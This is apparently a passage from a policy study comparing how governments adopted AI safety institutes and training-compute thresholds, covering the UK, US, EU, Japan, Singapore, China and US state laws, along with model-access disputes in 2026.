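A commentary on the *Qiushi* website used an event common to every government and a Western theory to reach a conclusion that suited Beijing. Zhong Yan (2026) wrote *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") within days of the Hugging Face intrusion. Zhong explained the intrusion using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because it has no other goal. Zhong then blamed the incident on America's market-led approach, criticised the EU for regulating too strictly, and praised Xi Jinping's proposals.

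### Telling borrowing, rivalry and independent invention apart

Since all three can produce similar policies, it helps to ask what each would lead a researcher to expect.

| What to look at | Borrowing | Rivalry | Independent invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Drafters start after they learn of the foreign policy | The government acts soon after a rival's move, or after a rival excludes it | The policy follows a problem at home, and may come before the foreign one |
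| Details | The two policies share details that the problem doesn't require | The adopter matches the visible parts, such as a title or a summit role | The policies share only what the problem requires |
| Where the effort goes | Into the tasks the original body performs | Into whatever other governments can see | Into the domestic problem |
| If the other government loses interest | The adopter reconsiders, if it was still learning from the original | The adopter relaxes, or moves into the gap | Little changes |

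By these signs, China developed its 2023 security assessments independently. The 2025 safety framework borrowed technical content, including American test questions. CnAISDA combines borrowing with rivalry. Its founders openly compared it to the foreign institutes. Their launch document listed the work of such bodies as evaluation, research and standard setting, which largely matched the three functions Britain had given its own institute. But the association took on almost none of that work at home and put its effort into representing China abroad.

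American policy provided a partial test of the table's last row. President Trump revoked the Biden order on AI in January 2025, and China launched its association about three weeks later. In April the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI that warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. A government that was only imitating Washington would probably have lost interest. China's persistence fits with its leaders being worried about the technology, but also with their seeing a chance to fill a gap in international leadership.

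The promised law may help decide between these explanations, because it will bind Chinese companies and earn China little credit abroad. If it requires tests for dangerous capabilities and names a body with the power to run them, Beijing is probably concerned about more than diplomacy. If it extends the content rules and leaves frontier risks to non-binding guidance, the case that China mainly wanted a seat in negotiations will be much stronger.

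## Safety institutes: how closely governments copied the UK

Of the three policy ideas, the safety institute looks most like a British export. In the thirteen months after Rishi Sunak announced one in October 2023, the United States, Japan, Canada and South Korea set up bodies with the same name, while Singapore and the EU gave similar duties to organisations they had created for other purposes. The differences in how governments organised and funded their institutes suggest that they borrowed the British name more than the design. But several institutes test advanced models with the companies' consent, as the UK's does, and copying explains that similarity better.

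### From taskforce to institute

The institute that Britain presented at Bletchley was the third version of the idea. Sunak's government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million, and safety was only one of the taskforce's aims. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and public service procurement. Ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities and its economy to adopt AI widely.

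The UK government renamed its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, and narrowed its job. Under the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute took over the taskforce's safety research and testing, while the technology department kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capabilities. Governments looking for a model in November therefore found a much more specialised body than the one that existed in April.

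The new institute's functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. Ministers wrote that it was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions about release.

### The American and Japanese institutes

The American institute had a different list of tasks. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) wanted it to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test new systems. The British institute's functions did not include authenticating content, but President Biden's executive order, which NIST (2023) gave as a reason for the American institute, did cover it.

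In December 2023, Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced a plan for an AI safety institute. He told an expert panel that the country needed an organisation to research evaluation methods and create standards. Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* reports that the plan also included accrediting AI companies and coordinating with the British and American institutes. The institute opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, according to the economy ministry's notice *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024).

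Japan built its institute by coordinating existing organisations, whereas Britain had hired specialists to invent new tests. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as a joint effort of ten ministries and five related organisations, with a council in the Cabinet Office for important matters. Its secretariat came mainly from the IPA and from staff on loan from companies and ministries. Araujo and colleagues found that the institute had explicitly ruled out doing its own research and development and planned to use other institutes' evaluations.

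### Seven bodies compared

The three institutes in what Araujo and colleagues call the "first wave" were technical government bodies that focused on safety and had no regulatory powers. Their shared functions were research, standards and cooperation.

Unlike that list, the British institute's three founding functions did not include standards, although ministers hoped its work would support them. Standards were prominent in the American and Japanese plans, partly because NIST already developed standards. The "first wave" model therefore combines features of three institutes, and later governments that followed it were not following Britain alone.

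The table shows how governments initially set up seven of these bodies. Most of the figures come from Araujo and colleagues and from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

| Jurisdiction | Parent body | Early budget | Power over companies | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Technology department | £100 million at first, then the 2024–25 amount each year to 2030, if still needed | None | Designs and runs its own tests, before and after release |
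| US | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | $10 million for 2024–25 | None | Develops tests and examines models by agreement with companies |
| Japan | IPA, under the economy ministry | Unclear | None | Studies test methods and adapts other institutes' work |
| Canada | Innovation ministry | C$50 million over five years | None | Plans evaluations, probably with partner institutes |
| Singapore | Infocomm Media Development Authority | S$50 million in 2022, before it became a safety institute | None as a safety institute | Tests models and the applications built on them |
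| South Korea | ETRI, a state-funded research institute | Not announced by September 2024 | None | Researches and carries out evaluations |
| EU (AI Office) | The European Commission's digital department | €46.5 million to set up | Enforces the AI Act | Evaluates general-purpose models for systemic risk |

The EU's AI Office fits the UK model least well. The Centre for Future Generations argued that it was not really a safety institute, because the Commission had designed it to enforce the AI Act and added a safety institute's duties only when governments announced an international network. More than 104 days after its launch, the Office still had no head for its AI safety unit, whereas the American institute had hired its head of AI safety within 74 days.

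### Evidence that governments borrowed from Britain

Singapore's Digital Trust Centre opened in June 2022, and the EU had been designing a body to govern AI since 2021, so neither organisation can have been copied from the UK's institute, although their later safety duties could have been. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee, dates Sunak's announcement of the British institute to 26 October. Gina Raimondo announced the American institute six days later. That is too little time to design a government body, so if American officials copied the UK, they drew on the taskforce or on what British officials told them privately. Japan had more time, since Kishida announced its institute seven weeks after the Bletchley summit.

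Contacts between the governments are easy to find, but Singapore's with Britain is unusually specific. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, saying at the launch that the two countries would build tools for evaluating frontier models together. Six months later, Singapore designated its centre as a safety institute. Canada signed a partnership with Britain in May 2024, but it had already promised money for an institute in April, so the agreement can't have prompted that decision, though earlier conversations might have.

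Of the features the institutes share, the name is the best evidence that governments copied the UK. A government that wanted to test models could have called the new body a laboratory, a centre or an office, but several chose "AI Safety Institute". The lack of legal powers is weaker evidence, because a body created without legislation usually has none. But the institutes' parent bodies, budgets and staffing vary too much to suggest that any government followed a detailed British design.

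Japan came closest to acknowledging British influence. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) traced its creation first to the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of G7 agreements that Japan had led, and then to the British summit at Bletchley. It did not credit the British institute. Araujo and colleagues went further, writing that the process leading to Bletchley had heavily influenced all three first-wave institutes. But they said explaining why the institutes emerged was beyond the scope of their study, so this is more an informed judgement than a finding.

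### How much each government took

No government copied the British institute in the sense used by David Dolowitz and David Marsh, whose scale of policy transfer runs from copying through emulation and combination to inspiration.

The United States is a case of combination. It joined the British name and the idea of a specialised testing body to NIST's standards work and the tasks in the executive order. Emulation seems too strong a term, because American officials never treated the British institute as the standard to meet.

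Japan emulated the UK institute. Kishida's government accepted the basic idea of a national body for evaluating AI safety, and planned from the start for it to work with the British and American ones, but chose its own structure and left out original research. Canada and South Korea probably emulated the UK too. Both took the name and the focus on evaluation and fitted them into their own research systems. By then, though, they could look to several institutes, so it is hard to say how much they took from the British one.

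Singapore's case is best described as inspiration. The government kept an existing centre and gave it a new role after agreeing to work with Britain. It has since developed its own emphasis. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that evaluators should test the applications people use as well as the models underneath. This makes sense for a country whose companies mostly build on other people's models.

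The EU copied the least from the UK. It joined an international group of safety institutes and may have adopted some testing methods, but it based the design of its office on its own law. The EU never had a safety institute in the sense of an advisory body that tests models with developers' permission.

### Software, joint tests and staff

Britain's most practical export was Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, which its institute developed and released in 2024 for anyone to use or modify. A tester supplies a set of tasks, specifies how the model should attempt them (with or without access to a web browser, for instance) and chooses a scoring method. Inspect then runs the tasks and records each attempt. Another team can run the same test on a different model, or repeat it to check the result.

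*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including in the United States, use Inspect, the British testing software. This is better evidence of British influence than the institutes' shared name, because an institute that runs its tests in Inspect has adopted British choices about how to structure and record them. Inspect is easy to adopt because it is free and doesn't commit a government to a view of which risks matter. It has some competition from Singapore's own tool, Moonshot.

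In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before each was released. The institutes could check each other's results, and the American one benefited from working with a much better-funded partner.

That November, experts from Britain, the United States and Singapore led a wider trial in which several institutes tested the same model to see how far their methods agreed. They used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so no institute needed a company's permission to take part.

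People moved between the institutes less than software did. The clearest link is Paul Christiano, who sat on the British taskforce's external advisory board before leading AI safety at the American institute. He was an American researcher who was well known before either body existed, so his two roles are as much evidence of how few people were qualified as of exchange between governments.

### The international network

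The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out both "safety" and "institutes", which is more accurate because many members were never safety institutes in the British sense.

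The United States stayed in the network and tried to shape it. Its renamed institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST (2026) reported that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of the center's efforts, such as its draft guide to automated testing, and that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests".

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first best-practice guide in July 2026, when members met again in Seoul, twenty months after their San Francisco meeting. *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside organisations that test language models for governments and businesses. It covers tests that software can score automatically, such as multiple-choice questions or written answers that a second model grades. It explains each step in order, from deciding what to measure and choosing tests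 to running them and looking for errors.

To compare models fairly, the guide recommends always scoring them by the same criteria but prompting them differently if needed, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weaker than it is. The guide calls the search for a model's best performance "capability elicitation". Without it, a tester could conclude that a model can't help with a cyberattack when the model only needed clearer instructions.

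The guide was the first joint text from the network Britain was coordinating, but it draws most heavily on an American document, NIST's AI 800-2, which calls the same process "performance optimisation". The guide also mentions both Inspect and Moonshot as sources of ready-made tests. By 2026, methods were moving in several directions.

The network agreed on a limited set of tests. The guide leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. Those are among the best ways to study the misuse and loss of control that governments warned about at Bletchley. The network had a sensible reason to start with automated tests, since new evaluators will probably begin with them too. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026),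 from the UK's AI Security Institute, says the next guides will pay particular attention to agents. Agents need that attention because the most serious incidents by then involved them.

### No power to demand a model

Six of the seven bodies in the table began without legal power to make a company hand over a model. Britain chose this deliberately. Ministers wrote in the founding paper that the institute's work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems", and that they would ask companies to give the institute the access already promised to the taskforce.

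There is little sign that other governments copied Britain's choice to give its institute no legal powers. NIST is not a regulator and has long worked through voluntary standards, so an institute inside it would have lacked powers whatever Britain did. Japan put its institute in an agency that promotes information technology. The early Japanese plan to accredit companies, which would have given the institute some power over them, also suggests that Kishida's government wasn't following Britain's example. It seems more likely that each government set up its institute in the quickest way available, which didn't involve a new law.

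Setting up institutes without passing a law had advantages. Britain and the United States could do it in months. Araujo and colleagues thought that the lack of regulatory powers also spared the institutes political fights and heavy procedure, which helped them stay small and specialised. Companies welcomed them too. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Meta's Nick Clegg all praised the British institute on the day it launched, and they would probably not have done the same for a licensing authority. Some AI companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work, though the think tank called this evidence anecdotal.

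By late 2026, voluntary access had produced useful results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. It is unclear how much of this cooperation was voluntary. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies gave access partly because they risked stronger enforcement if they refused. If so, the threat of a law secured some of the access that a law would have required.

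The first problem was delay. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* cites an April 2024 Politico report that many companies had not given access to their most advanced models before release. Clegg, who in November had looked forward to working with the institute, said many companies were waiting for Britain and the United States to agree on common rules. The request was reasonable, but an institute with legal powers would not have had to wait for that agreement.

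A more serious problem arose in September 2026, when Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model to a group of American organisations without giving it to the British institute. It was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior official explained the policy by saying "they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The administration wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners saw the models.

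The White House then changed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report of 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the two reports, but the interruption was longer for Anthropic, which had already held back Mythos 5.1 by 9 September. The reversal came too late for Britain to test that model before anyone used it.

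A British law might not have prevented this. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model and fine a company that refuses, but it applies only to models on the European market, and Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The US government could also use export controls to keep a model in the United States. Earlier in 2026, according to Stan, it had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Legal powers would help the British institute if a company wanted to sell in Britain but refused British testing, but they would help much less if the company's own government blocked access.

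The American institute has the same gap in its powers, but the gap matters less. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May 2026 American officials announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said they had renegotiated those with OpenAI and Anthropic. An executive order the next month promised a "voluntary process" in which companies would share models 30 days before wider release, and ruled out turning it into a licensing regime. Yet The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the administration was already choosing which organisations could use the most advanced American models. A company can find it hard to refuse a voluntary test requested by a government that can also restrict its sales. Britain adopted the voluntary approach first but has no comparable leverage over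 American companies.

### What the institutes imply for the four accounts

The official account explains the institutes' names and dates well. Officials knew each other, announced their institutes within days or months of one another and promised from the start to work together. They also created the network, which gave governments a reason to have an institute that could attend its meetings. But they mostly passed on a name, a purpose and a working relationship, and each government still had to decide what kind of organisation to build.

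Company influence is only a partial explanation. The companies' control over their models shaped the terms of testing, and their approval made the institutes easier to launch. But governments had their own reasons to avoid a new law, and nothing suggests that companies separately persuaded six of them to do without one. The events of September 2026 also showed that Anthropic's consent was not enough to get a model to British testers if the White House objected.

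The case for researchers' influence is strongest for the tests themselves. Araujo and colleagues date the growth of safety evaluation to late 2022 and early 2023, when companies and a few non-profit groups took it up. Britain, which had no institute then, later hired people from this field, gave them money and access to secrets, and made their work a government function. Other governments could learn about evaluation from the same researchers, so some of what looks like British influence may have come directly from the field.

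Domestic motives best explain why the bodies are so different. NIST wrote standards, Japan brought its ministries together, Singapore looked at applications and the EU enforced its law. Those differences follow from what each government already had, much as the literature on policy translation would predict. Domestic motives don't explain why so many governments acted within thirteen months, or why so many chose the same name.

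## Compute thresholds: whether governments borrowed from one another

Compute thresholds should be easier to trace than safety institutes because the numbers can be compared directly. The United States chose 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, and California, New York and South Korea later chose the same figure. The EU chose 10²⁵. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) groups these rules together, traces the practice of tying scrutiny to training computation to research papers from 2023, and calls 10²⁶ an emerging standard. Alternatively, lawmakers in each place may have wanted to single out the largest models, found that computation was easy to count, and picked their numbers separately. The evidence points to partial borrowing, in which the American states copied a federal number and the EU set its own with the American one in mind.

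### Why lawmakers count computation

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes one of the fullest cases for compute thresholds. Developers can estimate computation before training, so legal duties can begin before a dangerous model exists, whereas capability tests need a finished model. Computation also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training computation and how well a model predicts its data, and better prediction tends to bring wider abilities. Finally, a high threshold spares small developers, who can't afford that much computation.

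The six in the usual estimate (six times parameters times training tokens) has a simple origin. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives:

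6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost four times the EU threshold but less than half the American one. Under the rules as they stood in 2024, the model was large enough to trigger the EU's extra duties but not the American reporting requirement.

Outsiders can also estimate the total from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Reaching the EU threshold would therefore take about 5,300 of these chips running for ten weeks, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A cloud company would notice a customer that large without seeing the model or its data. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators have so far relied on figures developers report themselves.

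### From a research paper to an executive order

The number 10²⁶ appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, three months before it appeared in American policy. In an appendix on legal definitions, they considered a rule for any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, "for example, 10²⁶ FLOP". They liked the rule's simplicity and objectivity but made no definite recommendation. They also warned that better algorithms would let developers get more capability from the same computation, and suggested lowering the threshold over time according to a formula.

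President Biden's executive order of 30 October used the same number. Companies had to tell the government about any training above 10²⁶ operations that they had started or planned, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of any tests in which they tried to make the model misbehave. The order did not require such tests, but Heim and Koessler thought the reporting requirement would push companies to run them. The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, and required separate reports on very large computing clusters.

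The match with the July paper is suggestive, but officials could have reached 10²⁶ without it. Belfield puts the compute used to train GPT-4, one of the largest models of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so anyone who wanted the next power of ten above existing models would have picked 10²⁶. Officials do seem to have wanted a threshold above existing models, since *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it as designed for future models and notes that no publicly known model had reached it. The US government also had its own precedent, having restricted exports of AI chips according to their performance since October 2022.

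### How the EU arrived at a lower number

European negotiators were discussing special rules for the largest models before Biden signed his order. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, a session on 24 October 2023 seemed to bring them close to agreeing on stricter duties for the most powerful models. Google was already lobbying against using computation to identify these models. That same month, its *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) called computation "unsuitable to determine risk". Google would have had little reason to argue this unless negotiators were considering a compute threshold, so the EU almost certainly didn't get the basic idea from the American order.

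The EU settled on its compute threshold later. A compromise text from the Council of the EU (2023), which represents the member states, proposed two thresholds for systemic risk, one for training computation and one for the number of business users. On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report that negotiators had provisionally agreed on 10²⁵ operations. They had moved the number of users to a list of criteria for judging individual models.

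The best evidence of American influence on the EU's threshold is CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which says Biden's threshold became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. Laura Caroli, who worked on the report, had helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, so this is close to a first-hand account. But the negotiators had known the American number for more than five weeks when they chose one ten times lower.

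The EU and US thresholds were meant to cover different models. The EU Act targets models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, so its threshold had to include the best models of 2023. The American order was aimed at the next generation. Hacker (2023), a law professor, thought even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ was too high, because to his knowledge only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two others exceeded it.

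The tenfold difference is also smaller than it looks. Heim and Koessler report that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, which means it would grow tenfold in about 20 months.

The rest of the EU's design draws more on European law. The AI Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to show that it doesn't. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of these models must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. The EU's Digital Services Act already required online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess systemic risks. It was a European precedent for using size to decide who must assess such risks, including through the user threshold that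 negotiators dropped.

### The American states and South Korea

California's SB 1047 combined the federal threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a minimum training cost, and would also have covered some expensive modifications of existing models. After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, its author, Senator Scott Wiener, wrote SB 53, which kept the compute threshold but replaced the cost test with a revenue test. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

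New York followed California closely. CSIS found that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act used the same two main tests as California's SB 1047, and that the final version used the main tests from California's SB 53.

The wording of the California bills is stronger evidence of borrowing than the number, because two teams of drafters might independently choose the same power of ten but would be unlikely to write the same phrase. Biden's order covered models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations", and both SB 1047 and SB 53 use this phrase. The reference to integer operations is especially strong evidence, because developers mostly train models with floating-point operations and the EU Act mentions only those.

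South Korea seems to have drawn on both the EU and US models. Its AI Basic Act applies safety duties to systems whose cumulative training computation reaches a level set by presidential decree. The cumulative measure resembles the EU Act's, but the decree uses the American threshold.

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Added test | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | None | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
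| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None, but developers can contest the presumption | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | Applied from August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Signed September 2025 |
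| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Signed December 2025 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, set by decree | Further criteria on technology and risk | Identify and reduce risks, and prepare for incidents | In effect January 2026 |

### Why Britain set no threshold

A compute threshold needs a legal duty to trigger, and Britain had not created such a duty for developers of frontier models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* quotes a 2022 government paper saying Britain should "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". Regulators of particular fields, such as medicine or finance, care more about what an AI system does than about how much computation went into it. The institute that ministers founded in 2023 relied on companies' consent, so it didn't need a legal threshold either.

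Labour won the 2024 election after promising to regulate the most powerful models. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) still expected a bill that might require developers to share information before training. *From Turing to Tomorrow* found that the government had yet to keep its promise. In autumn 2026, Britain's institute still had no legal power to demand a model.

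The British case is evidence against a simple version of the claim that researchers spread the policy. Anderljung had advised the Cabinet Office, so British officials had unusually easy access to the idea of a compute threshold, but ministers did not put one into law. Officials may have used compute informally to decide which models to examine, since Belfield's 2024 paper includes the British institute among the bodies that tie scrutiny to compute.

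### Checking for borrowing

The four checks for policy borrowing are timing, a documented channel, shared details and acknowledgement. They give different answers for different laws.

The timing makes it unlikely that the EU took the idea of a compute threshold from Biden's order, but the order may have influenced the number the EU chose. The state laws and the Korean decree came much later, so their drafters could easily have known of the American figure.

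CSIS's evidence about how ideas spread fits the later laws better than the 2023 thresholds. CSIS argues that the frameworks evolved together because the same researchers, companies and civil society groups took part in several of them. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both that code and the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after his veto. These people could have made the later duties more alike, but European negotiators had settled on 10²⁵ before drafting of the code began, so work on the code can't explain the EU's number.

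The EU also differs from the American states in the details. It chose a different number and left out the lower American threshold for biological models, which would have been easy to copy. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) shows the effect of this omission. ESM3, a protein model, used about 10²⁴ operations in training, which is below the EU's automatic threshold but would probably have exceeded the American one for biological models tenfold.

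The shared number among the American laws is stronger evidence of borrowing because researchers who wanted compute thresholds proposed very different ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements with thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. People with similar fears, using the same unit, disagreed by a factor of up to 10,000, so the risk alone doesn't determine a particular number.

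On David Dolowitz and David Marsh's scale of policy transfer, California copied the federal definition but attached different duties to it. New York copied California's test, and South Korea combined European and American elements. The EU's number was at most inspired by the American one. The use of training compute as a measure may well have come from the research network, which promoted it early and in detail. Heim and Koessler mention that even an early draft of a Chinese AI law listed training compute among its criteria for "critical AI". Company influence is a poor explanation for the EU's threshold. Google DeepMind researchers had helped write the July paper that offered 10²⁶ as an example, but in Brussels that October, Google opposed any compute threshold. The EU adopted one anyway.

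### Objections to counting training computation

Critics mostly accept that models trained with more compute have been more capable in the past, but they doubt that a fixed compute threshold will keep identifying the models that matter.

The oldest objection to compute thresholds is that training can become more efficient. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, gives the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. For a model of a given size, a sixth of the tokens means roughly a sixth of the computation. If that saving held for the Llama model above, its total would fall from 3.8 × 10²⁵ to about 6 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold, with no loss of ability. Savings in smaller models don't always carry over to the largest ones, but developers have strong financial reasons to look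 for such savings.

Some models also use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3, the base for its R1 reasoning model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or a third of the EU threshold. R1 still competed with leading American models.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, creates a similar gap. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's abilities without repeating most of its training. Google raised this problem in 2023 and pointed out that two models trained with the same amount of compute could differ greatly in how carefully their developers had tested them.

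Much of a model's ability now comes from what happens after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes at this stage can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. A tenfold gain would equal the gap between the EU and American thresholds. They still recommended counting only the main run, because later training usually added about 1% to the total. The EU Act counts later training too, and that choice now looks better because developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

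Even a complete count of training computation leaves out the computation done when people use the model, and a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Heim and Koessler expected improvements after the main training run to be gradual and unlikely to advance a model by several generations, partly because some of them work best on large models. That expectation is less reassuring now because they wrote in 2024, just before the first reasoning models came out.

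### Thresholds as a first filter

The main reply to these objections is that a threshold only has to select models for closer examination. Heim and Koessler call it an "initial filter". They compare it to American environmental rules under which a certain concentration of a pollutant triggers a full risk assessment. What has to happen next depends on the assessment, not the concentration. Similarly, a regulator could use the amount of computation to decide which models developers must test, and the test results to decide which safeguards to require.

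Google wanted regulators to use performance tests from the start, and compared them to crash tests for cars. But it conceded that nobody had yet agreed on suitable tests for AI. Like a crash test, a performance test also needs a finished product, while one purpose of a compute threshold is to alert the government before the model exists.

The filter argument works well for large models that turn out to be harmless, because the developer can test them and ask for relief. It works much less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because nothing prompts anyone to examine them. The EU partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to designate smaller models. The Commission could designate ESM3, for example, but someone would first have to notice the problem. The main American state laws include no such power.

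Regulators can also update the threshold, although it isn't obvious whether they should raise or lower it. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because the same abilities need less computation each year. There may be reason to raise it if models above it prove safe, or if so many developers cross it that officials can't examine them all. Scholefield and colleagues note that Biden's order, the EU Act and SB 1047 all gave an executive body the job of revising their thresholds. The EU Act makes this an obligation, since Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, says the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the technology. The article contains no formula or timetable, so the Commission has to decide when an amendment is necessary.

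### How legislators responded in 2025 and 2026

American legislators mostly kept the compute threshold and changed the other criteria for coverage. After DeepSeek released R1, New York's bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computation, but legislators later removed this clause. CSIS suggests they probably realised that it would miss small but powerful models made in other ways. A Michigan bill instead uses spending, and would cover a model that cost more than $5 million to develop if its developer had also spent over $100 million on models in the previous year. This might include an efficient model from a large laboratory while exempting small companies.

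California considered a way to reach smaller developers but dropped it before Newsom signed SB 53. A draft of the bill would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if developers not at the frontier might create catastrophic risks, but extending the duties to them would have taken a new law. That process would have been slower but more democratic than the Commission's power to designate a model. It would also have partly addressed Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones.

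The revenue test makes the state laws even narrower. A company with little revenue escapes the heaviest duties no matter how large its model is. That protects start-ups, but revenue doesn't measure what a model can do, and a well-funded laboratory can train a very large model before it sells much.

The number of models the thresholds cover is uncertain. CSIS reported that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These are estimates, and the first group is probably incomplete because many developers no longer publish the figures needed to estimate computation. David Sacks claimed that a threshold of 10²⁵ was about one-hundredth of the computation used to train leading models, which would put those models near 10²⁷. If he is right, the leading developers have all passed the American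 threshold, even if outsiders cannot confirm it.

The EU added a lower threshold to decide which models count as general-purpose. The Commission first proposed 10²² operations, according to *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, and CSIS gives the current figure as 10²³. Models above the threshold need technical documentation and a copyright policy, but only those with systemic risk face the heavier duties.

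The Commission has been slower to deal with the higher threshold. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that reviewing it was among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had asked for an update but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ in the following months. The question became more pressing on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of such models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

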